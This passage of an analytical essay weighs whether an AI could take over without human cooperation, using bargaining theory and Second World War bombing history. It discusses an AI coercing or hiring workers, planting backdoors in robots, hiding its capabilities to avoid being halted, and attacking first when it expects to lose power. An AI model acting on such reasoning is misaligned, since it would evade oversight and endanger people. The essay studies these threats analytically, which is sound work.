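Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Lee thinks this is far too soon. In a 2026 conversation in *Asterisk* magazine, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

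Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robots. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but they are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is the AI that controls them, in which case better AI could make existing bodies productive. Lee thinks the bodies also fall far short of human ones. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it.

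Lee is even more concerned about reliability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out motor will not replace many workers. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take ten to twenty years to produce the hundred million or billion needed.

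Lee supports this with the history of simpler machines. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and thought the robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. This is reasonable evidence that physical technologies spread slowly, but weaker evidence about chip factories, because lunch deliveries have thin profit margins and AI companies are desperate for more chips. Cotra also mentions a route without humanoid robots, in which very intelligent AIs direct laboratory research and invent tiny self-replicating machines. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

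They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on much of this knowledge by then, because automating the specialists' work is profitable. She adds that AIs may become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

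Whether a takeover needs submission depends more on how many workers an AI needs before it becomes self-sufficient than on when it gets there. Cotra asked Lee about a partly automated system in which a thousand people do unskilled physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI can direct them. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Small tasks that robots can't do are scattered across the economy, in mines, forests and crawl spaces and up telephone poles. Even if a robot can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the rest.

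Neither of them has counted how many people an AI would need. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions, and she wants someone to map the whole production process and track how the number shrinks. Lee's point about geography is a good reason to doubt that a thousand people could run anything like the present economy. But an AI might not need an economy like that. A few mines and factories could be enough if it only had to keep itself running and stay in control.

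### What happens if an AI kills everyone too early

The research group AI Impacts published an argument that an AI which suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. The processors that AI systems run on last about five to seven years, and the supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated ever. Only a few companies, scattered across the world, can do each step, and others have found their methods hard to copy.

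AI Impacts argues that an AI planning to work out how to do all this by itself would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people could notice, since it is much easier to detect an AI making semiconductors than one lying about its goals. It could enslave or persuade the skilled workers until it had learnt from them, but it would have to win over all the relevant people around the world, which is harder than persuading a small group it chose. An AI that did not care about surviving might kill everyone anyway, but without long-term goals, it would also have less reason to seek power.

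The point about practice is weaker than it looks. If Cotra is right about the incentives, companies will pay for AIs to learn to run chip factories and power grids. People would see the AIs practising and consider it good business.

A reader of the post also complained that it overstates the difficulties by ignoring partial solutions that an AI would look for. One might be to run fewer copies. If half of an AI's chips failed every six years and it could get by on an eighth of them, it would have eighteen years to learn to make more, provided it could keep the power on. AI Impacts makes a strong case against killing everyone while AIs depend on people for electricity, but a much weaker case against takeover, because an AI could seize control and leave the necessary workers alive.

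The air forces in Pape's study did not rely on the enemy's power grid. American aircraft could knock out roughly nine-tenths of Iraq's electricity generation without cutting off their own supply of fuel, spare parts or crews. An AI that did this to the country that housed its servers would shut itself down unless it had a separate power supply, so it could safely destroy only what it did not need. Its workers could also resist by refusing to work, an option that bombed civilians do not have against an air force that does not rely on their labor.

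Some kinds of attack are much harder for an AI that still depends on people than for an air force. Such an AI is in a similar position to an occupying army that wants to use the factories of the country it has conquered.

### Whose submission would an AI need?

While an AI depends on millions of workers, it has to keep much of society intact, because the workers need food, transport and hospitals, and other workers to provide them. Many could also still interfere, since the people who run a power station, for example, can shut it down. The AI could still disarm armies and disable governments, but it could not incapacitate the whole population without losing the labour it needed.

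If the AI revealed itself at this point, it would need widespread submission. Millions of people would have to keep working for it, and anyone who could order or carry out a shutdown would have to choose not to. It would also need enforcers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states rely on voluntary compliance even for basic tasks like collecting taxes, and that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. Those people can refuse orders, so an AI without robot police would have to make its police submit as well as its workers.

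The optimist's argument from bombing is strongest if the AI depends on people. Pape found that hurting civilians rarely makes a government give in while it thinks it can win, and governments would have good reason to think they could beat an AI that needed millions of their people. But societies do sometimes submit to a stronger power. Schelling notes that Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, because the threat of violence was enough to make the Danes submit. The AI also might not reveal itself, in which case people who believe they are working for an ordinary company would keep the power on without submitting.

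An AI that depended on only a few thousand people would need their submission and could try to disable everyone else. Cotra thinks that when the number is down to thousands or hundreds, takeover with the help of "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes a serious possibility. The national loyalties that Pape describes would offer much less protection, because the AI could look for the few thousand people who did not share them. It would still have to protect and supply these workers while it disabled the society around them, which could be very difficult if Lee is right that the essential jobs are spread around the world.

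How much obedience the AI needs also depends on whether it could replace workers who refused. Suppose that a thousand people each have an essential skill that nobody else has, and that each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing to work. The probability that nobody refuses is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the AI would more likely than not lose an essential skill even though each person was almost certain to obey. Cotra's workers with earpieces could not deprive the AI of a skill by refusing, because the AI supplies all the expertise and could give the earpiece to someone else. As AIs learn more of the specialists' tacit knowledge, individual workers lose bargaining power even if the number of jobs stays the same.

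Lee hopes people with earpieces would not tolerate their situation. But a few thousand isolated workers, like soldiers under fire, would be much less able to hold out than a government.

An AI that depends on nobody needs no one's submission to keep running. Schelling says that force alone can keep people out, drive them away and kill them. Whether a government would rather fight than surrender would then matter only insofar as it affected how well people fought.

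At Cotra's stage of adequacy, an AI could just about manage without people, but removing them would cause a catastrophic fall in output, so it might have good reason to bargain over their labour. It would have no such reason at the stage of supremacy. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would hinder a superintelligence in building a power plant or designing an experiment. They compare this with chess, where a human and an AI together now play worse than the AI alone. If the superintelligence wanted varied perspectives, it could design a wider range of minds than humans can offer.

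### Help without submission

Schelling's rule implies that an AI that needs human labour also needs human collaboration. The AI may not have to threaten anyone to get it, since people also work for money or for a promise of better treatment later, and some do not know whom they are working for.

Karnofsky gives examples of all three. AIs might offer allies valuable inventions or ways of making money in return for renting servers. They might promise their helpers better treatment once AIs are in charge. Or they might get unwitting people to manufacture robots with hidden back doors that let the AIs take control later. An AI might need such help only for a while. According to a review in The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first.

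An AI that needs workers might be able to hire them instead of coercing them. This is a serious problem for the optimistic argument that an AI would have to coerce its workers and that coercion usually fails. A study of threats can't show how many people would accept a good salary, or how many would notice that their employer was an AI with plans of its own.

Help could even lead to a loss of control without any AI planning it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because AIs replace them in one role after another. They argue that these systems serve human interests partly because people deliberately control them, for instance through voting or consumer choice, and partly because the systems have always needed people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour,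 and about 70 per cent of spending is by consumers, most of whom have money because they can do useful work.

States also rely on citizens for taxes, and on soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or defend a hated government. Kulveit and colleagues compare a heavily automated state to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would have little to fear from a strike or a protest.

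AIs could go from needing millions of human workers to needing none without an attack, because people would automate the jobs themselves. Each step might seem sensible at the time. A company that kept close human oversight of its AIs could lose business to one that did not, and a country that relied on human soldiers could fall behind its rivals. People might stay rich for a while and still hold elections, yet have less and less effect on what happened. In the worst case, AIs would outcompete them for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

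In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that might slow it down, such as political movements against AI. He thinks major social conflict could break out before very advanced AI arrives, simply because people anticipate it.

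Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, making it harder to protect people's economic power through politics. That obstacle is plausible, but it doesn't show that opposition would fail, and Jedlička is right that a forecast of this kind needs an account of how people would fight back. The bombing record doesn't help much here, because light bombing made people angry at the attacker, and gradual disempowerment may have no attacker. Opponents of automation would also have to act fairly early, because strikes are much more powerful while the economy still needs millions of workers.

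## Would an AI that could disable its opponents still threaten or bargain?

An AI strong enough to disable its opponents might still prefer them to give in, because a war could destroy some of its machines or the power stations and chip factories it was fighting over. It might also lose the war. Pape thinks an attacker would nearly always rather get what it wants through coercion than win a total victory and then impose its demands.

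Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* describes how Genghis Khan at first followed the Mongol creed of killing the defeated, but later forced captives, including children and old men, to march ahead of his army, so that they would be the first to die if anyone resisted. In 1847 the United States traded Mexico City for everything it wanted from its war with Mexico. It did not have to say what it could do to the city, because the Mexican government already knew what American guns had done to Vera Cruz. Germany got a similarly easy surrender from the Netherlands in 1940, after bombing Rotterdam.

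### The bargaining model of war

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why wars happen when both sides would do better to agree on the result beforehand and skip the fighting. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c(A) and c(B), whoever won. A then expects p − c(A) from war, and B expects 1 − p − c(B). Both prefer peace if A's share of the prize, x, satisfies:

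p − c(A) < x < p + c(B)

Suppose an AI would win a war against humanity with probability 0.8, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize. The AI expects 0.7 from fighting and people expect 0.1, so any deal that gives the AI between 0.7 and 0.9 of the prize suits both. Such a range exists however strong one side is, as long as fighting causes some loss. Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither likes gambling on all or nothing.

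A deal that both sides prefer to war can still be terrible for the weaker one. The most that people can keep is 1 − p + c(A), which is their chance of winning plus the war's cost to the AI. If the AI were certain to win at a cost of 1% of what is at stake, people could keep at most 1%. Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so an AI that wanted the whole future might treat heavy losses as trivial.

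The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. He leaves out vastly stronger AIs because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows, and so has less reason to bargain.

Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, adds the AI's need for human labour to the calculation. He considers an AI that cares nothing for people and asks how much it would ever agree to leave them. Let θ be the fraction of its output that it could produce without them, and γ the fraction that it would lose in a conflict. The AI will never accept a deal that gives people more than:

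(1 − θ) + γ

If an AI could manage 90 per cent of its output alone and would lose 5 per cent in a conflict, the most people could get by bargaining would be 15 per cent. They might well get less, because an AI that bargains hard enough only has to give its workers enough to keep them working. If the AI needed nobody and nobody could hurt it, the limit would be zero.

Even if people would probably lose a war with an AI, their ability to do damage gives it a reason to settle, which stubbornness alone would not. Mohseni accepts that an AI might leave people alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But he points out that an AI with open-ended goals would have a use for their land, energy and materials.

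### Why the two sides might miss a deal

Even if an AI would gain from a war, it might gain more from a deal. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI does at least as well by confronting people as by staying peaceful, conflict is the only equilibrium. But neither side can offer the other anything, so the game can't show that bargaining would fail.

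Disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, while people think it has only a 0.2 chance. The AI won't accept a share smaller than 0.7, and people won't offer more than 0.3. Goldstein expects disagreements like this because there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory. Some people may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no reason to bargain.

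The AI could try to correct the mistake by telling people how strong it was, but Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows why this might not work. Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, so they refused real compromises. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence about the Russian forces and a plan that exploited it. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan could have ruined it.

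An AI that relied on a secret backdoor into an army's computers would have the same difficulty, because proving that it could disable the army would show the army what to repair.

Mohseni finds a related problem with testing. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI does better to hide its abilities, provided hiding is easy enough and capable AIs are not too common. This is true even of an AI that shares human goals, if it values continuing to operate. People would then lack the information they need to judge what deal would be reasonable.

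The advantage of striking first can also rule out a deal. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each like best to shoot the other in the back. Let p(f) be A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and p(s) its chance if B does. No peaceful division is stable when:

p(f) − p(s) > c(A) + c(B)

Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.8 if it took people by surprise, but only 0.3 if they cut off its servers first. The difference of 0.5 is larger than the 0.2 that the two sides would together lose by fighting, so under any agreement at least one side would gain by breaking it. Fearon doubts that states often face such an extreme situation, and notes that European leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. Such a situation seems more likely with an AI, because a single act of sabotage or a single shutdown might decide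 the conflict.

### An AI that expects to become weaker

War can break out even if everyone agrees about the odds and nobody gains from surprise. Suppose the prize is now worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps it for that period and any later one. The AI has a 0.8 chance of winning in the first period. By the second period, people will have built a rival AI, and the first AI's chance will have fallen to 0.2. A war still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, once.

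If the AI attacks now, it expects 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, people can give it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, people could fight and expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so they won't leave the AI more than 0.3. Peace therefore gives the AI at most 1.3, so it attacks.

| | AI | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| The best peace for the AI that people would keep | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
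| A promise of 0.8 to the AI in both periods | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The last row would suit both sides better than war. But in the second period people would get 0.2 by keeping the promise and 0.7 by fighting, and the AI can work this out in advance. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a particular deal to war but at least one of them would have a reason to break it later.

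With these costs, a loss of power leads to war only if the AI expects its chance of winning to fall below 0.4. At 0.4, people would leave it as much as 0.5 in the second period, so it could get at most 1.5 from peace, the same as from war.

The same arithmetic applies if people are the ones losing power, the case that worries Goldstein most. AIs tend to improve as companies give them more data and computing power. They may also gain some abilities suddenly, or help to design their own successors. If people had a 0.8 chance of shutting an AI down now and a 0.2 chance later, they would have the same reason to attack at once. An AI that expected this might attack first.

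Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders ran a serious risk of war partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. In his analysis, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it later.

### Could people make a promise that an AI would believe?

The commitment problem undermines coercion as well as peaceful bargaining. According to Schelling, a threat can succeed only if the victim can do what the coercer demands and believes that complying will bring relief. An AI that threatened people would therefore have to demand something they could deliver and convince them that it would stop there.

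An AI might demand that people never switch it off and never build another. No government can guarantee that everyone will comply. If people did comply, they would give up their means of enforcing whatever the AI had promised in return. Goldstein describes a bargain over an off-switch as a bargain over a shift in power, and thinks compromise over such shifts is unusually difficult. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, largely because its leaders expected him to use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a costly war that both had clearly wanted to avoid.

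Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over an AI's right to improve itself, since even a limited improvement shifts some power. That seems too pessimistic, because Fearon argues in a footnote that such disputes lead to war only if even the smallest possible concession changes the odds sharply. People could allow small improvements one at a time and see how the AI behaved after each. An off-switch would be harder to concede in small steps, since it may be of little use unless it works on every copy of the AI.

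Some AI safety researchers have studied a more modest kind of deal, in which people pay a misaligned AI to admit its misalignment and help them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* treats credible commitment as a fundamental challenge, because an AI that doubts it will be paid needs a better offer. For example, an AI that would accept a guaranteed payment of 0.1 would need an offer of 0.4 if it saw only a one-in-four chance of being paid. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that AIs are poorly placed to judge human promises, because people control so much of the information AIs receive.

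*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more optimistic and recommends deals that people can verifiably complete soon. This could work well for buying help from a weak AI, but not for a promise never to switch the AI off, because that promise can never be completed. *Making deals with early schemers* is mainly about AIs that have no good chance of taking over, and it predicts that an AI powerful enough to do so probably wouldn't want a deal.

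### Could an AI promise restraint?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a similar problem between countries, which is how the United States, if it were about to gain overwhelming power from AI, could convince its rivals that it would not use that power to destroy them. Good behaviour today is weak evidence, because a country may act differently once nobody can stop it. A penalty for breaking the promise might also look small compared with what the country could gain. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage, then break its word. Even a sincere government might change its aims, or lose office to people with different ones.

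An AI would have at least as much trouble as a human in convincing people that it would keep a bargain. People could not easily tell an AI that accepted limits from one that was waiting for a better opportunity, and its developers might replace it with a version that had different goals. It would also have little reason to protect its reputation if its victims could never act against it again.

Patell and Guest suggest that a country could instead make it very difficult, or even impossible, for itself to destroy its rivals. An AI could do something similar by leaving people in control of equipment it needed. But it could then no longer disable them safely, so it would solve the problem by giving up the advantage that caused it.

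Complete trust may not be necessary. Patell and Guest point out that rivals who are unsure whether overwhelming power is possible, or who expect to catch up, need only enough reassurance to make war look like the worse option. For similar reasons, people deciding whether to shut down a profitable AI might accept a fairly weak promise. This would make war less likely without making the promise more reliable.

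If fighting broke out, the AI and humanity might both prefer to stop short of trying to incapacitate each other completely. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a side can expect to do better by fighting a limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

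Human armies have conventions that help each side expect restraint from the other, such as stopping at a border or sparing civilians so that the enemy will spare theirs. Goldstein worries that an AI may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return. Fearon is less concerned about coordination problems like this, because two sides that want the same outcome should be able to arrange it by talking. That is a fair reply if the AI and people can believe each other.

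### Monitoring, shared institutions and limits on growth

One of Goldstein's proposals for making war less likely is to measure AI capabilities better and learn more about how the systems work, so that the two sides disagree less about who would win. This would not help in the two-period example, where they already agree. Monitoring could still make promises easier to trust, for instance by letting an AI check that nobody was building a rival.

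Limits on the growth of capabilities address the shift in power directly. Fearon observes that a rising state can gain by giving up a source of its new strength, because this removes its opponent's reason to attack. If people could convincingly give up building the rival AI, the first AI's chance of winning would stay at 0.8 and it could accept a deal, but that deal would give it between 0.7 and 0.9 of the prize in every period. If people could never reverse the deal, they would have agreed to a takeover. They would do much better to limit the AI's growth before its chance of winning became so high.

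Mohseni also favours acting early, because people have to negotiate any arrangement that binds an AI and will get better terms while they can still halt its development. He warns against halting AIs for their capabilities alone, since that rewards them for hiding what they can do.

Goldstein's other proposals give AIs a stake in peace. Governments could let AIs own property and make contracts, so that they would lose valuable trade by going to war. Governments could also let them take part in democratic politics, on the grounds that democracies almost never fight one another. That finding comes from states run by humans, so it is weak evidence about AIs. The argument from trade is stronger, but Mohseni replies that trade restrains an AI only while it gains more from trading than from taking. Laws also have to be enforced, and once people can no longer do that, the outcome depends on the goals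 of whichever AI can. Shared institutions therefore look most useful while AIs are powerful but still need people or have reason to fear them.

### Nuclear threats

Pape doubts that punishing civilians makes states give in, except when the threat is nuclear, which he thinks no state could resist. A society has no time to adapt to nuclear damage, and nationalism no longer sustains resistance, because it makes little sense to accept terrible losses for a nation that will not survive them.

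The formula for the value of resistance, R, shows why the threat doesn't have to be very believable. The government that values a province at 100 and has an even chance of keeping it can expect 50 from resisting. If it rates the harm from a nuclear attack at 10,000, a 1 per cent chance of one is an expected harm of 100. R is then 50 − 100 = −50, so the government should give up the province.

Pape's main example is the end of the Korean War. In 1953 China was refusing to concede a few remaining issues, chiefly the return of prisoners of war. The United States threatened nuclear bombing and stepped up conventional air attacks to make the threat more credible, and China agreed to the American terms in June. Stalin had died in March, which made American leaders less afraid of Soviet retaliation.

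In Pape's theory, fear of retaliation is the main limit on nuclear coercion. A state that can destroy its attacker is very hard to coerce, so to coerce the nuclear powers, an AI would need a large advantage over them or little to lose from their weapons. Schelling remarks that the threat of damage does not work against an unmanned vehicle. An AI with many well-protected copies might be similarly hard to threaten, but one that relied on the world's power grids would have a lot to lose.

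Pape also expects states to use nuclear punishment rarely, because it would damage the territory they want and give them a reputation for barbarism. An AI that needed no allies might not care about its reputation, but it could still care about damaging the territory.

If Pape is right, the failures of conventional bombing give little reason for optimism about an AI that has nuclear weapons, or biological weapons of similar power, because its threats might succeed where bombing did not. An optimist would have to argue that the AI couldn't acquire these weapons, or that people could deter it from using them.

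Only four of Pape's forty cases are nuclear, so his claim about nuclear coercion rests more on reasoning than on a long record. China, moreover, was conceding the terms of an armistice, not its own future. Societies that expect genocide do not surrender, so nuclear threats would be most useful to an AI that wanted something limited, such as for people to leave its servers running, and could persuade them that they would survive if they agreed.

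## How far did bombing destroy Germany's capacity to fight?

Germany in 1943–45 is a good test of incapacitation because its leaders would not give in, so the Allies had to keep destroying its means of fighting until little was left. In January 1943 British and American leaders told their bombers to attack the German economy and German morale until Germany's "capacity for armed resistance is fatally weakened". Harrison and Voth (2025) point out in *War of attrition* that the military chiefs took this to mean weak enough for an invasion to begin. The official plan therefore always relied on armies to finish the war, although some airmen hoped to win it by bombing alone.

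Much of the evidence comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). The Survey's staff followed the Allied armies into Germany, inspected several hundred factories, cities and other sites, and questioned nearly all the surviving political and military leaders. They also captured production records, which are better evidence than the interviews. In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the historian Adam Tooze criticizes the interrogators for believing Karl Otto Saur, a senior armaments official who had reason to boast.

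### Arms production rose under attack

German arms output in February 1944 was 2.3 times its level in early 1942, when Albert Speer became armaments minister, and that July it reached a record 3.3 times that level. Speer padded the July figure by adding production from the first week of August, but Tooze does not doubt that output rose steeply. About two-thirds of the increase came from the aircraft industry, which Allied bombers had attacked most heavily. Output fell after July, but in January 1945 it was still roughly at its February 1944 level.

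The Survey attributes this mainly to unused capacity. Hitler had planned for short wars, so German industry was far from fully mobilised when the heavy bombing began. Many factories ran only one shift a day, fewer women worked in industry than in the First World War, and there was plenty of unused machinery to replace what the bombs destroyed. Brutality also contributed. Tooze describes how the Fighter Staff, an emergency body that took over aircraft production in early 1944, made a seventy-two-hour week normal and used tens of thousands of concentration-camp prisoners. The Fighter Staff also took materials and capacity from the tank industry.

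British night raids on cities did little to stop any of this before the autumn of 1944. The Survey studied ten bombed cities in detail and found that production usually dropped moderately after a raid and largely recovered within a few weeks. Most factories were on the edges of the cities and escaped serious damage.

Although output rose, the bombing may still have slowed its growth, and Tooze thinks it did. From March 1943 British bombers repeatedly attacked the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel production. According to HistoryNet, he argues that the raids left industry short of 400,000 tons of steel a month and caused a crisis in the supply of parts. Arms output then did not grow steadily until February 1944.

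The Survey's figures for the Ruhr look less dramatic, with steel production down by about 10 per cent. In their own records, the steelmakers attributed more of that loss to air-raid alerts than to damage. But even a fairly small loss of steel can stop weapons production from growing if extra weapons need extra steel. Tooze told the historian Laurence Rees that by the summer of 1943 the British had the German war economy "by the throat", but that they let it recover by switching their attacks to Berlin.

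### Ball bearings and aircraft factories

American planners preferred to bomb a few factories whose loss would stop many others. Ball bearings seemed an ideal target because war production required them and about half of Germany's were made around one town, Schweinfurt.

On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and in September its factories made only 35 per cent as many bearings as before. The Germans shot down 36 of the bombers. When 228 bombers returned on 14 October, they again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 aircraft and another 138 came back damaged. The Americans could not sustain such losses for long, and they did not attack the town again for four months.

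The German government used the time to appoint an official with unlimited power to requisition workers and materials, and he began to disperse the industry. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. Many machines had also survived in the ruined buildings. By the autumn of 1944 production was back at its old level despite further raids, and the Survey found no evidence of "any measurable effect on essential war production".

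Harrison and Voth cite a later study by the economist Mancur Olson, who found that Germany had more than enough ball bearings before the raids, so the government could give the remaining supply to the most important users. War production needed bearings, but it could continue with half as many. American commanders did not realise this at the time. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, they overestimated the loss because production fell by less than the visible damage suggested.

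The attack on aircraft factories had a similar result. In the last week of February 1944 American bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on them, yet the German air force accepted more new aircraft in March than it had in January. It accepted 39,807 in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. The Fighter Staff had split production into small units that were much harder to hit.

Dispersal took a lot of resources, though. In the year to November 1944 German industry relocated 4,100 factories, which Harrison and Voth say used more than 70 per cent of the available construction materials. By some German estimates, dispersal reduced the number of Messerschmitt fighters built between the summer of 1943 and early 1944 by up to half.

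But the German air force collapsed even as it received more aircraft. American bombers now flew with long-range fighters, whose pilots had orders to seek out German fighters rather than just protect the bombers. Tooze reports that Germany lost a third of its fighters in February 1944 and more than half in March, and that it lost as many pilots in five months as its entire complement. Germany could replace the aircraft, but the new pilots had too little training to survive for long. When the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June, German aircraft in the west flew only 275 sorties, while the Allies flew 14,000.

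### Fuel

Germany made most of its fuel, including all its aviation petrol, from coal in about a dozen large synthetic plants. Most of the rest came from oil wells in Romania and Hungary. Before May 1944 the Allies attacked oil targets only occasionally and seldom followed up, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production*. American bombers suffered heavy losses in a low-level attack on the Romanian refineries in August 1943, for instance, but deliveries to Germany kept increasing until the Allies attacked again the following April.

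The campaign against the synthetic fuel plants began on 12 May 1944, and by July bombers had hit every major one. Their monthly production fell from 310,000 tons to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. The government put as many as 350,000 people to work repairing the plants and building new ones underground, but the plants were too large and complicated to disperse easily.

Leuna, the largest plant, shows how much work it took to keep one target out of action:

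- After the attack of 12 May, several thousand workers had it partly running again in about ten days.
- Bombers returned on 28 May, and by early July it was back at 75 per cent of capacity.
- They shut it down again on 7 July, and by 19 July it had reached 53 per cent.
- After another attack on 20 July, it took a week to recover to 35 per cent.
- Seven more attacks between 28 July and 7 October kept it closed until the middle of October.

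From the first attack to the end of the war, production at Leuna averaged 9 per cent of capacity. The Allies attacked the plant twenty-two times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, more than they dropped on the whole ball-bearing industry.

The fuel shortage reached the armed forces quickly. From May onwards Germany used more oil than it produced, and six months later it had almost exhausted its stocks. The air force cut pilot training further, and in August it reduced the time for running in new engines from two hours to half an hour. When the army attacked in the Ardennes in December, it had too little fuel and counted on capturing Allied supplies. It failed to capture them, and many tank units ran out of fuel and were lost. In early 1945 the Germans gathered 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet advance, but the tanks could not move for lack of petrol and the Soviet army overran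 them.

The same attacks reduced the supply of explosives. Two of the synthetic plants also made 60 per cent of Germany's nitrogen, which farmers needed for fertiliser and the army needed for shells. The government protected the army by diverting nitrogen from agriculture, but by the end of 1944 agriculture had hardly any left. Factories began to pad out the explosive in shells with rock salt. Anti-aircraft crews received orders to fire only when they were sure of hitting a plane that was attacking the site they protected.

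Even so, Germany held out longer than some Allied planners expected. SHAEF, the Allied supreme headquarters, calculated in its 1944 paper *Axis oil position* that eliminating two-thirds of German oil production could cause a collapse. By September synthetic production was down by about 95 per cent and Soviet troops had taken the Romanian oilfields, but the German army fought on for more than seven months.

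### Railways, canals and coal

German industry ran on coal, most of which travelled by rail or canal. *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945* (Mierzejewski, 2007) describes the railway as central to Speer's whole system of arms production. The Survey likewise calls the attack on transport the decisive blow against the economy.

Heavy attacks on railway yards, bridges and trains inside Germany began in September 1944. On 23 September bombers cut the two main canals linking the Ruhr with the north coast and central Germany. Three weeks later a bomb at Cologne set off a demolition charge the Germans had placed on a bridge, which blocked the Rhine.

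The railways first lost the ability to sort mixed trains of parts and manufactured goods, which had to pass through the bombed yards. Coal shipments held up better but also fell. The railway's Essen division, which served the Ruhr, loaded 21,400 coal wagons a day at the start of the year, 12,000 after the September raids and 9,000 the following January. By February the Allies had almost completely cut off the Ruhr. The railway's own stock of coal dropped from eighteen days' supply in October to four and a half in February. Some locomotives then stood idle for lack of coal, which made coal even harder to move.

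| | Before the loss | Later level | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweinfurt ball bearings | Level before August 1943 | September 1943 | 35%, with full recovery by autumn 1944 |
| Synthetic fuel, per month | 310,000 tons | 17,000 tons, September 1944 | 5% |
| Synthetic aviation petrol, per month | 175,000 tons | 5,000 tons, September 1944 | 3% |
| Synthetic nitrogen, per month | 75,000 tons | 20,000 tons, end of 1944 | 27% |
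| Railway wagons loaded, per week | 900,000 | 214,000, early March 1945 | 24% |
| Tanks and armoured vehicles, per month | 1,616, August 1944 | 1,854, December 1944 | 115% |

German tank production peaked in December 1944, when fuel was already desperately short. Freeman, Lewin and Mason write that in the last six months of the war, German forces often had more tanks and aircraft than they could fuel. A count of weapons can therefore badly overstate what an army can do.

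The transport crisis reached the front more slowly than the fuel shortage because military trains had priority. During 1944 the army could still send off its trains, but it could not tell when they would arrive. Couriers rode with shipments of tanks so they could report where a train was if it got stuck. The Survey thinks assembling the troops for the Ardennes offensive was probably the last such effort the railways in the west could have managed. Total economic output held up fairly well until November and then fell week by week. On 15 March 1945 Speer told Hitler that the economy would inevitably collapse within four to eight weeks. The Survey accepts that Allied armies overran the German front before the full effects of the economic collapse had reached it.

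### Why the early attacks failed and the later ones worked

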